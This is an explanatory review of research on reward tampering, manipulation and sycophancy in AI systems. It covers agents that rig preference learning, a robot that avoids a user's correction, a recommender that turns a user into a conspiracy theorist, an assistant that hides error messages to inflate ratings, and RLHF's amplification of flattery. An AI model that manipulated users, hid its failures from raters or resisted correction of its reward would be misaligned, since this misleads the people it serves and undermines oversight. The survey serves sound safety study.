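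The paper also describes agents trained on a small grid, where a square with money stands for banking and a square with a stethoscope stands for medicine. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1, and an agent that has asked nobody gives the two goals equal weight. When both parents would say doctor, the agent learned not to ask. It went straight for the money, which gave a reward of 4.9 under its equal weighting but −0.1 by the parents' standard. When the mother was certain to say banker, another agent walked over to ask her before collecting the money, and the unnecessary detour lowered its reward by 0.4.

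A chatbot can influence a person's answer by how it words the question. The café owner may answer differently if the assistant asks whether she wants to follow her dream than if it asks whether she wants to risk her savings. If her answer sets the assistant's goal, and one goal is easier to score well on, the assistant has a reason to ask the question more likely to lead to that goal.

### Counterfactual reward learning

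As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the agent's goal to something it can't affect. Suppose someone tells a new agent to maximise whatever reward function they will put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can put its own reward function in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have put there had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging a note, because the forgery doesn't show what the person would have written. In general, designers choose a default policy, and the agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

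In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. When both parents would say doctor, the counterfactual agent went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and expected to earn 5.2. It earned 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, while the counterfactual agent earned 5.0. But the experiment defines the mother's answer as the correct goal, so part of the counterfactual agent's advantage comes from that definition.

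The drawback is that designers have to settle a lot in advance, including a default policy and precise definitions of "asking" and "parent". The paper concludes that a process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. That seems to be a problem for deference, because people want to correct a running system when they got something wrong in advance. If the default is never switching the assistant on, the assistant would also ignore anything the café owner came to want after talking to it, even if a good argument had changed her mind.

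### Feedback tampering in causal diagrams

The child's choices can be checked by hand. For more complicated systems, researchers can draw a *causal influence diagram*, which shows the agent's decisions, the things they affect and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control something if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. In the paper's recommender example, one such path runs from the system's choice of posts, through users' opinions, to clicks, which are the reward.

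A path in the diagram makes the incentive possible but doesn't prove that it exists. The arrows don't show how large each effect is, so the posts might barely affect opinions, or opinions might barely affect clicks. A missing path is more informative because, if the diagram is right, it rules out the incentive however large the effects are.

The same paper suggests removing the path through opinions by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks. A separate model, trained beforehand, predicts what the original user would click on. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, but choosing posts the user would like still does. The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts, for instance by estimating how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. The redesign removes only the incentive to change opinions, so posts can still change them as a side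 effect.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used these diagrams to study systems whose reward function people update while the system runs. They call an agent's inappropriate influence on those updates *feedback tampering*. In their example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the robot passes by. The robot can also change the reward for each object by standing on certain squares. A standard agent, which maximises the total reward it will receive, sets a reward for both rocks and diamonds and then collects them all.

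The paper compares several designs that could avoid this. In one, the robot judges all future states by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by making a future reward function more generous. But if its current reward function mistakenly favors rocks, and it takes into account that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it would always keep its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

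Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed goal, as in an assistance game, so every path in the diagram from the corrections to the reward passes through the robot's later actions. The robot's only reason to influence the corrections is to make them more informative. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can. This supports the claim that a system has less reason to flatter people if it treats their feedback as evidence.

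The result has limits. Everitt and colleagues point out that a robot that seeks informative feedback might interrogate the user by force. The result also depends on the designers' assumptions about how people err, and the usual assumption that users are roughly rational doesn't cover feedback the robot has itself corrupted. Counterfactual learning avoids this last problem, but only if the robot can predict how the user would have responded under the default policy.

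### People whose wishes change

All of these designs become harder to assess if the person's wishes can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose *cognitive state* changes over time. This state includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges the system. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. Designers then have to decide which version of the person should judge the system.

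Their main example is Bob, who at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some or do nothing. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he is a believer at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his original state. The two versions of Bob judge the actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
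| Believing Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, meaning that Bob judges each step as he is at that step. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because original Bob is judging. Each later one earns 100, because believing Bob is. Over H steps, always showing them is therefore worth 100(H − 1) − 100, or 100H − 200, while always doing nothing is worth 10H:

| Steps planned | Always show | Always do nothing |
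|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob as he is. If it plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Once Bob is one, he really does approve, so the system doesn't need to misread his feedback or tamper with a sensor.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the numbers are right, concluding that the system left Bob better off overall assumes that we can add up rewards across time and compare the scores of different versions of a person, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Having original Bob give a much lower score to becoming a believer would not resolve the disagreement, because believing Bob could raise his own score in response, original Bob could lower his again, and so on indefinitely.

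An obvious alternative is *initial reward*, which judges everything by the preferences the person had at the start. If the system starts with original Bob, it does nothing. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he happens to lose interest, it draws him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system periodically may not help, because the system will have kept Bob a believer, and he will still want conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even though he would later have come to question them.

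A system that maximizes initial reward, which scores outcomes by the person's original preferences, can still change those preferences. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The system serves this ambition by persuading him to become one. He then hates being a poet and rates each step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still goes by his original preferences.

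### How far ahead the system plans

Bob's example suggests that developers could prevent manipulation by making a system plan only a few steps ahead. Researchers disagreed about this before 2024, and Carroll and colleagues explain why both sides were partly right. A longer planning horizon can allow influence that takes many steps to carry out, and it can give the benefits of influence more time to outweigh the initial drawbacks, as with Bob. But it can also bring long-term drawbacks into the system's planning that a shorter horizon would leave out.

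A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click uses such headlines, but one that optimizes over a longer period may avoid them. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could also reward a recommender for building up an addictive habit that takes weeks to form.

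The paper also proves a general result for a simple class of models. In these models, a person starts with one reward function, a particular action can switch them to another, and they can never switch back. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, then with a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the switch. This is because the initial loss of reward happens only once, while the gain continues for as long as the system runs.

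The word "average" matters here because some gains fade. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influencing the person yields a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone yields 1 per step. Influence yields more total reward for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and less for any other length. A developer who tested this system only at 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence the person.

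This matters for whether a chatbot is rewarded for each reply or for whole conversations. Scoring single replies removes the incentive for influence that raises the reward only later in the conversation, but not the incentive for flattery, which can raise the reward as soon as the user reads it. Experiments are needed to measure how well short horizons work in trained systems, but the theory already shows that they aren't a complete solution.

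### Which version of the person should judge

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives, each based on a different answer to that question. None is both safe and useful in all of their examples.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Turns Bob into a believer if the system plans three or more steps ahead |
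| Final reward | The person at the end | Turns Bob into a believer even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeps a believing Bob as he is, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Makes Derek a poet, and allows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not change how their wishes develop | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
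| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Allows clickbait, and keeps a believing Bob as he is |
| Privileged reward | A version that the designers choose | Depends on that choice, and can still make Derek a poet |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Does nothing whenever those versions disagree enough |

Final reward is the objective that matters most for today's chatbots, because Carroll and colleagues regard it as similar to ordinary RLHF. Annotators rate an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves something out has already affected them when they rate it. The comparison is loose, and the paper also lists RLHF under myopic reward, but both objectives can reward influence that works within a single answer.

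ParetoUD (short for Pareto *unambiguous desirability*), which the paper introduces, is the most cautious of the eight. The system may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it must pick one that no other policy improves on for every version. The only policy that passes for Bob is doing nothing, which seems right.

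But the same rule also does nothing for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but once she is exercising, she wants them, including on days when she is tired. In the paper, her case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy theories". Any objective that depends only on those numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will either nudge Diana and radicalise Bob or leave both of them alone.

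This is why the eight objectives fail in similar ways. If the system can change the preferences it is judged by, it has a reason to make them easy to satisfy. Fixing those preferences in advance avoids that but can hold a person to views they would have outgrown, and requiring an action to be acceptable under every preference the person might come to have often rules out every action. Diana's case differs from Bob's because most of us think it is legitimate to encourage exercise but not conspiracy theories, and the model doesn't include that judgement.

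A model could record the missing information, for example by asking people whether they approve of changes in their own preferences. Carroll and colleagues grant that this might help, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. Their result covers only eight objectives and a few tiny examples whose numbers they chose, so it is not an impossibility theorem. They also note that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

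It is also not always clear what counts as doing nothing. A trainer app can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, the paper treats showing ordinary news as doing nothing and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Objectives that compare the system with inaction all have this problem.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A system can also get undeserved approval without changing what anybody wants, if the people who rate it can't see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies RLHF with such raters and identifies two problems. The system may make its results look better than they are, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*, or give up real value to show raters how good its results are, which it calls *overjustification*.

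The two follow from simple bookkeeping. For any policy, the average value that raters perceive can be written as

perceived value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

RLHF selects for the value that raters perceive in a policy. It can therefore select a policy with lower true value than the best available only if raters overestimate that policy more than the best one, or underestimate it less. Greater overestimation is called deceptive inflation. Reducing underestimation in a way that lowers true value is called overjustification.

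As an invented example of deceptive inflation, suppose an assistant files the café's tax return and succeeds 60% of the time. A successful filing is worth 10. If the assistant displays its error messages, the owner can repair a failed filing, which is then worth 2. The average value is 6.8, which she perceives correctly. If the assistant suppresses the messages, she can't repair anything and a failure is worth −5, so the true average falls to 4. But she takes the absence of error messages to mean success and rates every filing 10, so training on her ratings favours the assistant that hides its errors.

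Overjustification is less intuitive because the rater ends up better informed. The paper compares it to a PhD student who looks to an adviser for direction. Suppose a student who only does research produces work worth 10, but the adviser sees little of it and guesses 6. If the student spends part of each week on progress reports, the work is worth only 8, but the adviser rates it at 8. The adviser's feedback therefore encourages the reports, and the adviser gets less research without having been deceived. A chatbot that pads its answers with explanations of how thorough it has been may be doing something similar.

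Reducing one of these problems can worsen the other. Rewarding visible proof of success makes errors harder to hide, but also gives the system more reason to spend effort on producing proof. Letting raters see more without added effort would reduce both problems, but people often most want help with tasks they can't easily check.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* also analyzes direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The problem comes from what the raters saw when they made the comparisons, so removing the reward model doesn't solve it.

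An assistant that shares the user's goal may hide information for her benefit, but one trained on her ratings has an incentive to hide information whenever doing so raises her ratings, even if it leaves her worse off.

### The Era of Experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a prominent 2025 proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, can be tested against these results. Silver and Sutton argue that future agents should learn mainly from their own experience over long periods, and much less from human data. The agents' rewards would come largely from measured outcomes, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or exam results for someone learning Spanish. A neural network would combine the measurements into a reward, and the user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are, would adjust that network over time.

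This would fix one weakness of RLHF, because a reward based on the café's accounts could reflect a later bankruptcy. Heart-rate readings are also harder to influence through flattery than a person's ratings.

But user feedback still ultimately determines what counts as success, and the agent talks to the user. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, there is a path from the agent's actions, through the user's feedback, to its future reward function and so to its reward. People can also modify the learning process while the agent runs, and Armstrong and colleagues say this almost certainly makes the process riggable. The proposed agents would also pursue goals over months or years, and in Bob's example influence is worthwhile because the horizon is long.

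Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in his 2025 essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that a capable agent trained this way could do better by deceiving or manipulating the user than by serving them, and would have a reason to stop people from changing its reward function. Silver and Sutton's paper addresses this kind of worry by arguing that people could correct a bad reward function step by step, because it can adapt. For example, if an agent were told to make paperclips, its reward would be adjusted when people showed signs of concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources.

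Gradual correction works on the robot with the rocks and diamonds if it plans as though its reward function will never change, because it then has no reason to avoid the user. Correction fails if the robot anticipates it. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that common learning algorithms may differ in this respect, with some variants of SARSA taking future changes into account and Q-learning ignoring them. So Byrnes's objection doesn't apply to every possible agent, but Silver and Sutton's answer requires an agent that doesn't anticipate correction, and being able to correct the reward function doesn't ensure that the agent is of this kind.

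The measured outcomes help only to the extent that the user's feedback can't override them. The system might need months to persuade a user to walk 10,000 steps a day, but only one conversation to convince her that 4,000 is enough. She would then report that she is satisfied, and the reward function would adjust to match.

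## What preference data and reward models show about sycophancy

A model can become sycophantic without planning to influence anybody, unlike Bob's recommender, which plans several steps ahead, or the child who works out which parent to ask. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, training on their ratings makes those answers more common. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how strong this preference is and how much sycophancy it explains.

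### Early measurements

Ethan Perez and colleagues made some of the first measurements of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their tests, a user gives an introduction that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks a multiple-choice question on the topic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses the opinion test and scores a model by how often its answer matches the user's view. Because people disagree on these topics, the score can't show that the model is wrong to agree.

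Agreement with users tended to rise with model size, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). But Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that Perez's team also found sycophancy in large pretrained models, before any human feedback, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed it. In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. The early tests therefore left it unclear whether human ratings caused the sycophancy.

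Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it. When users hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 said it had made a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%, often when the original answer was correct.

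The researchers then looked for a cause of sycophancy in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen, with the other features held equal. The regression correctly predicted the workers' choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

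Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the features most predictive of which answer was preferred, though in some versions of the analysis an assertive tone mattered more. Each feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time. Truthful answers also had an advantage. Matching the user's views includes harmless cases, such as giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe.

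In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues generated persuasive answers endorsing each of 266 common misconceptions, and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The endorsement outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. The endorsement usually lost to a correction that explained the user's error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well highly persuasive flattery can score than of how often flattery wins in ordinary data.

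Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated mistakes about poems more often, and its feedback on arguments became more biased towards the user's opinion. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues note that reinforcement learning did not remove this sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalised it.

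### How a small lean grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic and when it makes it less so. They start from the usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for moving away from the reference model, which they call the base model. If training solved this problem perfectly, the probability of each answer y to a given prompt would become

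π_β(y) = π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

Here π_base(y) is the answer's probability before training, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation pressure β is high when the penalty is light. In this model, training only reweights answers the base model could already give, and the formula contains no term for the user's future beliefs or any goal concerning them.

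In one of the paper's test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says she thinks it can, though it can't. Suppose the base model agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her otherwise, and that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the difference between two answers' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Here the odds are 60 to 40 in favor of the agreeing answers, so their rewards are higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. At pressure 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, from 3:7 to 4.5:7, which raises the agreement rate from 30% to 39%. At pressure 5, training multiplies the original odds by 1.5 five times, a combined factor of about 7.6, and the agreement rate reaches 76%.

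This table adds a weaker lean of 56%, roughly the largest effect of a single feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression, and a case in which raters lean towards correction:

| Pressure β | Raters choose agreement 60% of the time | 56% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 41% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 59% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 83% | 1% |

The raters in the first column are wrong about this prompt 60% of the time, but a model under high pressure is wrong almost every time. With this much pressure, RLHF moves the model towards whichever answer scores higher instead of reproducing the raters' mixture of opinions, so even a slight majority can dominate. In the last column, the same pressure nearly eliminates sycophancy.

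### The covariance result

Real answers don't all get one of two rewards, so Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Then

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the base model's answers. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights exp(β · r) than correcting ones. If p is the base model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the right-hand side becomes

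p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the muscle example at pressure 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.15, or about 0.09, so agreement rises from 30% to 39%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base model is confident, which partly protects it. If the model agreed with the user only 1% of the time, the same 60% lean would raise agreement to about 1.5% at pressure 1 and 7% at pressure 5. So reducing sycophancy before reinforcement learning also reduces the effect of a biased reward.

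When the pressure is low, the weights are nearly proportional to the rewards, and the direction of change depends only on the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. At higher pressure, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth, an unusually clear one, gets 3. Corrections then average 0.3, so at pressure 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At pressure 2, the clear corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and agreement falls to 7%.

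A similar result holds for *best-of-N selection*, in which a system generates N answers and shows the one with the highest reward. The change in agreement is N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Selection depends only on how the answers rank, not on the size of the gaps between their rewards. In the muscle example, every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so selection returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N answers agrees. With four attempts this happens 76% of the time, and the figure would be the same if raters preferred agreement by only 51 to 49.

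### Why a majority is not enough

Raters' preferences affect the mean reward gap only through *mixed pairs*, comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. A comparison of two agreeing answers can show which is better written but says nothing about whether agreement is worth more than correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a *mixed-pair bias*:

B = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)]

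P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, and some set of rewards can reproduce all the raters' choice probabilities under the Bradley-Terry rule, B equals the mean reward gap. In that case, the reward favours agreement if and only if B is positive.

B can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time, because the logarithm gives lopsided defeats a lot of weight. Using that simpler majority test in place of B can therefore give the wrong sign. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the bias is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so agreeing answers have the lower average reward.

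That negative number should give a developer little reassurance, because it determines the direction of change only when the pressure is very low. By pressure 1, training has almost eliminated the fawning answers, ordinary agreeing answers have become more common, and agreement has risen from 30% to about 37%. The average reward can therefore count against agreement even when a majority prefers it, and training can still increase agreement.

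Real preferences may also not fit the Bradley-Terry rule, for instance if raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper constructs a case with four answers in which the mixed-pair bias is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward gap is −0.07. It also proves that the gap is always positive when the bias is large enough relative to the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

### Reward gaps in real reward models

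Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are by taking factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and adding pressure from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored all 128 with public reward models built from human comparisons.

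The reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, which the paper calls *positive reward tilt*, and gave corrections the higher average reward on the remaining 60 to 70%. Positive reward tilt was slightly more common when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user only suggested an answer.

They then divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. With the same reward model, sycophancy rose as N grew on prompts with positive tilt but fell on the others. This helps explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts as well as the strength of optimisation.

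The split is not a fully independent test, because the same reward model defined the two groups and picked the winning answers. It does show that scores for answers written to specification carry over to answers a model gives without such instructions. To test training itself, the paper compares only one model before and after reinforcement learning, and the later version was more sycophantic overall.

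Shapira and colleagues instructed the model to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the supportive answers may also have sounded more encouraging or confident. They did not control for length or sentiment, and part of the tilt could come from reward models scoring a warm tone higher. Their largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use larger private ones.

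They found similar rates of tilt in all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found much larger differences among five public reward models. It measured how often a model that had ranked the correct answer highest switched to a wrong one because the user suggested it. The rate ranged from about 12% for one 8-billion-parameter model on a general question set to 87% for DeBERTa on school mathematics. Within one family, the 8-billion-parameter version switched less often than the 0.6-billion-parameter version on all four question sets, so a better reward model may help.

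### Subtracting the gap

If the problem is a reward gap, developers can try to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose a corrected reward, r − λA, for prompts in which the user's claim is false. The penalty λ is

λ = max(0, log(m₁/m₀) / β)

In the muscle example, λ is 0.405 at any pressure. At pressure 5, the reward multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.6 and the penalty divides them by 7.6, so the model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty doesn't change how the reward model ranks corrections by clarity or agreeing answers by quality of writing. The paper proves that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the base model, this one is closest to the policy ordinary RLHF would have produced.

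The penalty removes only the increase in sycophancy, so a base model that was wrong 30% of the time stays that way. In more complicated cases, the right penalty also depends on the pressure. In the example with occasional fawning answers, it is zero at very low pressure and about 0.30 at pressure 1. Calculating it for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper suggests a single penalty that holds sycophancy constant on average. Some prompts would then get too much correction and others too little.

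The hard part is detecting whether an answer agrees with the user. Users often imply their views rather than state them, and an answer can endorse a claim by leaving out the objections. Like a reward model, any detector makes errors that training can exploit. For example, an assistant might learn to open with a token disagreement and then support the claim. The penalty also has to apply only when the user is wrong, or it will discourage the assistant from agreeing with people who are right. Developers could train on claims they know to be false, but they would be relying on the assistant to generalize to other claims.

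Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Editing reward models directly has had uneven results. *One Bias After Another* found a direction in the models' internal activations that separated agreement from disagreement, and removed it. One model's rate of switching to the user's wrong answer fell from 36.5% to 16%, but another's rose from 76% to 89% on mathematics questions.

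Penalising one bias can also push a model towards a related one, which is the subject of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). According to the paper, Beigi and colleagues found that reward models represent sycophancy and excessive length in much the same way, and that a model trained to exploit either one also showed more of the other. A developer who penalises agreement should therefore check whether answers have become longer or more confident instead.

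Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or AI judges, but the evidence for AI judges is not encouraging so far. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested Gemma, a Google model, by having it compare answers using the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. The reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Even when the researchers forced that weight to be negative, a more sycophantic answer sometimes won because imprecise grading had given it a lower sycophancy score.

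*From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study from Meta, also tested AI judges. Its researchers searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that could lead a judge to reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model on grading instructions that emphasised these values, and compared it with models whose instructions played them down. After 1,000 steps, the first model showed about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Some values picked at random raised sycophancy and others lowered it, so the effect depends on what developers ask the judge to look for.

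### What later audits found

The Meta study also checked human preference data on a larger scale than Sharma and colleagues did. It used an automated grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, to score how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user. The datasets were HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, usually between answers from two different models; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries and was designed to capture differences in values.

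| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Share won by the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The researchers call this signal weak and argue that this undermines the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. For example, when the user's factual claim was valid, the more agreeable answer was preferred more often, by 14 to 15 percentage points, in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

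The datasets differed on false claims. For those about morality or relationships, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. As the consequences of a claim became more serious, the overall margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

The lean towards agreeable answers is small, but optimisation could turn it into a large change in behaviour. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in two of the datasets, just under the 60% in the muscle example. The comparison is rough because these figures mix true and false claims, and because a more agreeable answer may still correct the user, only more gently. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, the figures also don't hold other qualities equal, so the more agreeable answers may have won for other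 reasons.

The audit is more convincing as an argument against a single explanation for all preference data. Its results for Community Alignment suggest that raters favour correction under some conditions. It also points to a subtler risk, which is that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the reward model to score agreement highly in general. The reward model might then reward agreement with false claims too, particularly when it can't detect that they are false.

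*ELEPHANT* (2025) measured *social sycophancy*, or excessively protecting a person's desired self-image, in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or suggest indirect courses of action. Comforting language isn't necessarily sycophantic, and accepting a mistaken framing seems more harmful, so these results give at most partial support for blaming sycophancy on the ratings.

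### Sources other than raters

Shapira and colleagues' theory explains how a reward changes the base model's rate of agreement, but not where that rate comes from. To investigate this, Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a claim about the answer, and measured how far the claim shifted the model's probabilities. Measuring this shift matters because a model that rarely changes its answer may just have been more certain at the start.

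Every pretrained model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claims than to those of an unreliable source. But pretrained models largely stuck to their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it was built from.

Some of those versions had only been trained to imitate example answers and had not yet gone through preference training. A model can therefore start giving in to objections before people's ratings are used as a reward, although Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found most of the increase at the preference stage. Different forms of sycophancy may have different origins, which would explain some of the conflicting results since 2022.

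Preference training can also spread sycophancy when the comparisons have nothing to do with agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces this to the choice of *teacher model*, the model developers use to generate the preference data. The study measured how often a model gave up a correct answer after the user challenged it, averaged over 11 challenges such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". An audit of the ratings could easily miss this problem, because no individual example has to be sycophantic.

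### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. Raters may like answers that sound supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the user's mistake and choose the answer they think is right. If the second reason matters much, this preference should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, which they call *author-coupled* labelling. They conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than rating by strangers does, but they did not test this.

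Developers use author-coupled labelling. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta asked the annotators for its Llama 2 model to write a prompt first, much as Anthropic had done in the project behind HH-RLHF. User feedback is also author-coupled, because users rate responses to their own prompts. If the conjecture is right, replacing annotators with users would worsen the bias in the ratings even if the system could not identify gameable users.

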